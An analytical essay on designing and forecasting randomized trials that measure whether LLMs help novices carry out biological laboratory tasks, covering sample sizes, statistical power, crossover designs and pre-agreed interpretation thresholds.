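Righetti also assumes that a capable PhD biologist is ten times as likely to attempt an attack in a given year as a capable STEM graduate, and 30 times as likely as someone in the third group. On those assumptions, PhD biologists would account for about half of the expected attempts now, before allowing for people the police stop. With AI coaching, their share would fall to about a tenth, because many more people in the other two groups would have the skill and Righetti assumes they would become twice as likely to try. Whether experts or novices would make most of the attempts therefore depends on how much AI helps novices. These are one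 person's estimates, and the rates of attempted attacks are especially uncertain.

Whether experts benefit sooner is an open question. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This is some evidence against a large early gain for experts in laboratory work, though the report covers ordinary research rather than a controlled comparison on one task.

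Active Site has raised the possibility of testing PhD students. Forecasters could then predict the uplift for both groups. Anyone who thinks experts benefit sooner should forecast more uplift for the PhD students, and the trial could prove them wrong.

Expert trials are harder to run. METR points out that experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define in novel research, and work on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. Experts also differ a lot from one another, which makes small groups hard to compare. A crossover trial reduces that problem by giving each person one task with an LLM and a similar task without one, in random order. If a person's two results have a correlation of $\rho$, the crossover needs only $(1-\rho)/2$ times as many people as a trial with two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.6, 60 experts would be as informative as 300. However, people remember what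 the LLM taught them, so those who use it first may also do better on the second task.

### Missing stages and outdated models

The Active Site trial did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and its cloning task was simpler than cloning in real projects. Hong and colleagues list both among the trial's limitations. These simplifications made success easier than it would be for an attacker working alone, so they don't explain the low success rates. But they limit what such a trial can show about AI, because a model might help more with planning and purchasing than with cell culture.

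Both sides can use this objection. A worried critic can say that the trial left out the stages where AI helps most, and a sceptic can dismiss a future finding of large uplift because the organisers supplied the laboratory. To address this, Peppin and colleagues propose analysing the whole chain of steps. Forecasts suit this approach because people can give a separate probability for each step, as Righetti's reviewers did, and researchers can then check the forecasts for the steps that are safe to test. The other steps will remain matters of judgement, but the two sides will know which step they disagree about.

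The speed of AI development is a harder problem. METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial, and participants got access to only some of them. By the time the paper appeared, its results were for an earlier generation of models. Forecasts of the 2025 trial are still a valid way to test the forecasters, but policymakers want to know about current models.

METR proposes using trials to check faster tests. Developers would still run benchmarks on every new model, and a trial about twice a year would show how closely the scores match what people can do. This assumes that developers can tighten safeguards if a trial later finds a danger. They can do that with a model that runs on their own computers, but not with one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and keep.

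Researchers can check more quickly by comparing new models' advice with the transcripts of an old trial, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. This requires no new participants or laboratory, so researchers could repeat it whenever a model comes out and give the results to forecasters. But better advice might have led a novice to ask different questions or make different mistakes later, so only another trial can show whether more people would have finished.

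### Explaining away a result

People on both sides can also keep their beliefs by reinterpreting a result. Either the novices' lack of practical skill or the models' bad advice could explain the 2025 result, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about a repeat of the study with better models.

In 2025, 12 people in the LLM group completed the cloning task. If practical skill was the main obstacle, better advice would give more people a workable plan, but most of those additional people would fail in the laboratory, so the number who finished would stay close to 12. If bad advice was the main obstacle, about 25 would finish, according to the earlier calculation from the participants' notebooks. A group of 77 is usually large enough to distinguish 12 from 25. People who commit to one of these numbers now will find it harder to change their explanation afterwards.

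Forecasts can't help settle a dispute if nobody publishes the study, and they help only a little more if the published report is brief. For example, Peppin and colleagues record that Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 found "minor uplift", with unclear statistical significance and an unspecified number of participants. Gupta and colleagues list what appears to be the same trial as having 30 expert participants and no significant uplift. Both descriptions can be true, but a judge would resolve the question "Did Claude 3 provide uplift?" differently depending on which one they read.

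Giving the success rates to an independent judge would solve this for trials whose organisers agree to it beforehand, but not for a trial that a company runs in secret.

### Forecasts for a repeat

A repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models could be the next test of the forecasters. The median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for the LLM group were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2030 forecasts ran from 8% to 15%.

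A trial of the same size could barely test these numbers. In a group of 77, the difference between 7% and 11% is about three people. If the true rate were 7%, between 2 and 10 people would succeed about 96% of the time. If it were 11%, the result would still fall in that range 78% of the time.

Suppose two people disagree about whether the true success rate in a 2026 repeat will be 7% or 11%. The fairest rule is that the lower forecast wins if six or fewer people succeed, and the higher one wins if seven or more do. That rule would give the wrong result 29% of the time if the true rate were 7%, and 24% of the time if it were 11%.

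The same trial could settle a larger disagreement. If one person expects 7% and another 25%, they can divide the outcomes at 11 successes. The result would then favor the wrong side less than 2% of the time, whichever person was right. A repeat can therefore settle more when the two sides are further apart, but nobody will know how far apart they are until they write down their forecasts.

### How many people would a trial need?

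It takes many more participants to measure the effect of LLMs than to rule out a very high success rate, because both groups' results are subject to chance. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with an average of $\bar{p}$, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$
n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}
$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people per group, four times as many as in 2025. (The minimum of 250 given earlier applies to a one-sided test like the one in the 2025 trial.)

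| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 6.6% and 13.2% (doubling) | 320 |
| 6.6% and 19.8% (tripling) | 100 |
| 20% and 40% (doubling from a higher rate) | 80 |
| 55.3% and 68.8% (the cell culture results in 2025) | 200 |
| 7% and 11% (LLM groups in 2026 and 2030) | 800 |

According to the last row, a trial in 2026 and another in 2030 would each need about 800 people in the LLM group to have a good chance of detecting the rise that the median respondents predicted. The third row shows that groups of about 80 would be enough to detect a doubling if easier tasks or more time raised the success rate without LLMs to 20%.

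### Designing the next round

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but it is much less useful for ruling out danger once models outscore experts. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle to trials than money, and suggests that AI companies could pool funds or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

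A trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million at the 2025 trial's average of about $12,400 per participant. The true cost would probably be lower, since METR says most of the costs are fixed. Laboratory space could also be a problem. The 2025 trial already ran in morning and afternoon sessions, and 640 people would need about four rounds in the same laboratory. At eight weeks each, the rounds would take most of a year, and developers would release new models during that time.

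Trials every six months involve the same trade-off. After two years, four trials of the original size would together have about 306 people in each group, nearly enough to detect a doubling. But the combined result would average over several generations of models, so it would show whether LLMs had helped during those two years and be weaker evidence about the newest ones. METR also mentions a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting participants as new models appeared. That would give a steadier record, but would still include few people for any one model.

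Measuring finer outcomes, such as success at each step, would get more information from each participant. With 77 people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to about 76%, a risk ratio of 1.4. A rate that started at 6.6% would have to reach about 22%, a risk ratio of more than 3, to give the same chance of detection. Hong and colleagues recommend tracking progress step by step for this reason. Active Site acknowledges that success at a single task is a less direct measure of the ability to complete the whole sequence. Forecasters could predict both outcomes and state how far progress on the early steps would change their forecast for the last step.

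The two sides should also agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Suppose they adopt a threshold of 10 percentage points of uplift, as in Righetti's scenario, and repeat the trial with groups of the same size. If five people in the internet-only group succeed again, the 95% confidence interval would support these conclusions:

| Successes among 77 people with LLMs | Conclusion about an uplift of 10 points |
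|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | The trial rules it out |
| 6 to 21 | The trial can't tell |
| 22 or more | The uplift is at least that large |

The middle row covers success rates from 8% to 27%, including some that would alarm many people. With 320 people per group, the row would cover only rates from about 12% to 22%. Writing the table before the trial would stop a sceptic from treating 12 successes as reassurance and a worried expert from treating them as proof.

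People who agree about the threshold may still disagree about the risk. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of outbreak risk was about 2.3 times as high if LLMs raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25% as if only 5% succeeded. Righetti's estimate rises almost sevenfold for a gain half that size. The two aren't directly comparable, because Righetti's scenario involves a harder virus and workable attack plans, and the survey also counted accidents, which raise the risk with or without AI. Asking everyone about the same result and the same kind of outbreak in a future survey would show how much of the difference is real disagreement.

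Early forecasts would give developers more time to prepare safeguards. METR estimates that recent safeguards against dangerous biology requests took software teams months to build, and argues that they should be ready before a trial shows they are needed. If forecasters give a substantial chance that the next trial will cross the agreed threshold, a developer can start building them without waiting for the result. There may soon be another trial to forecast, since the developer Reflection writes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its wet-lab trials for more capable models are at an early stage.
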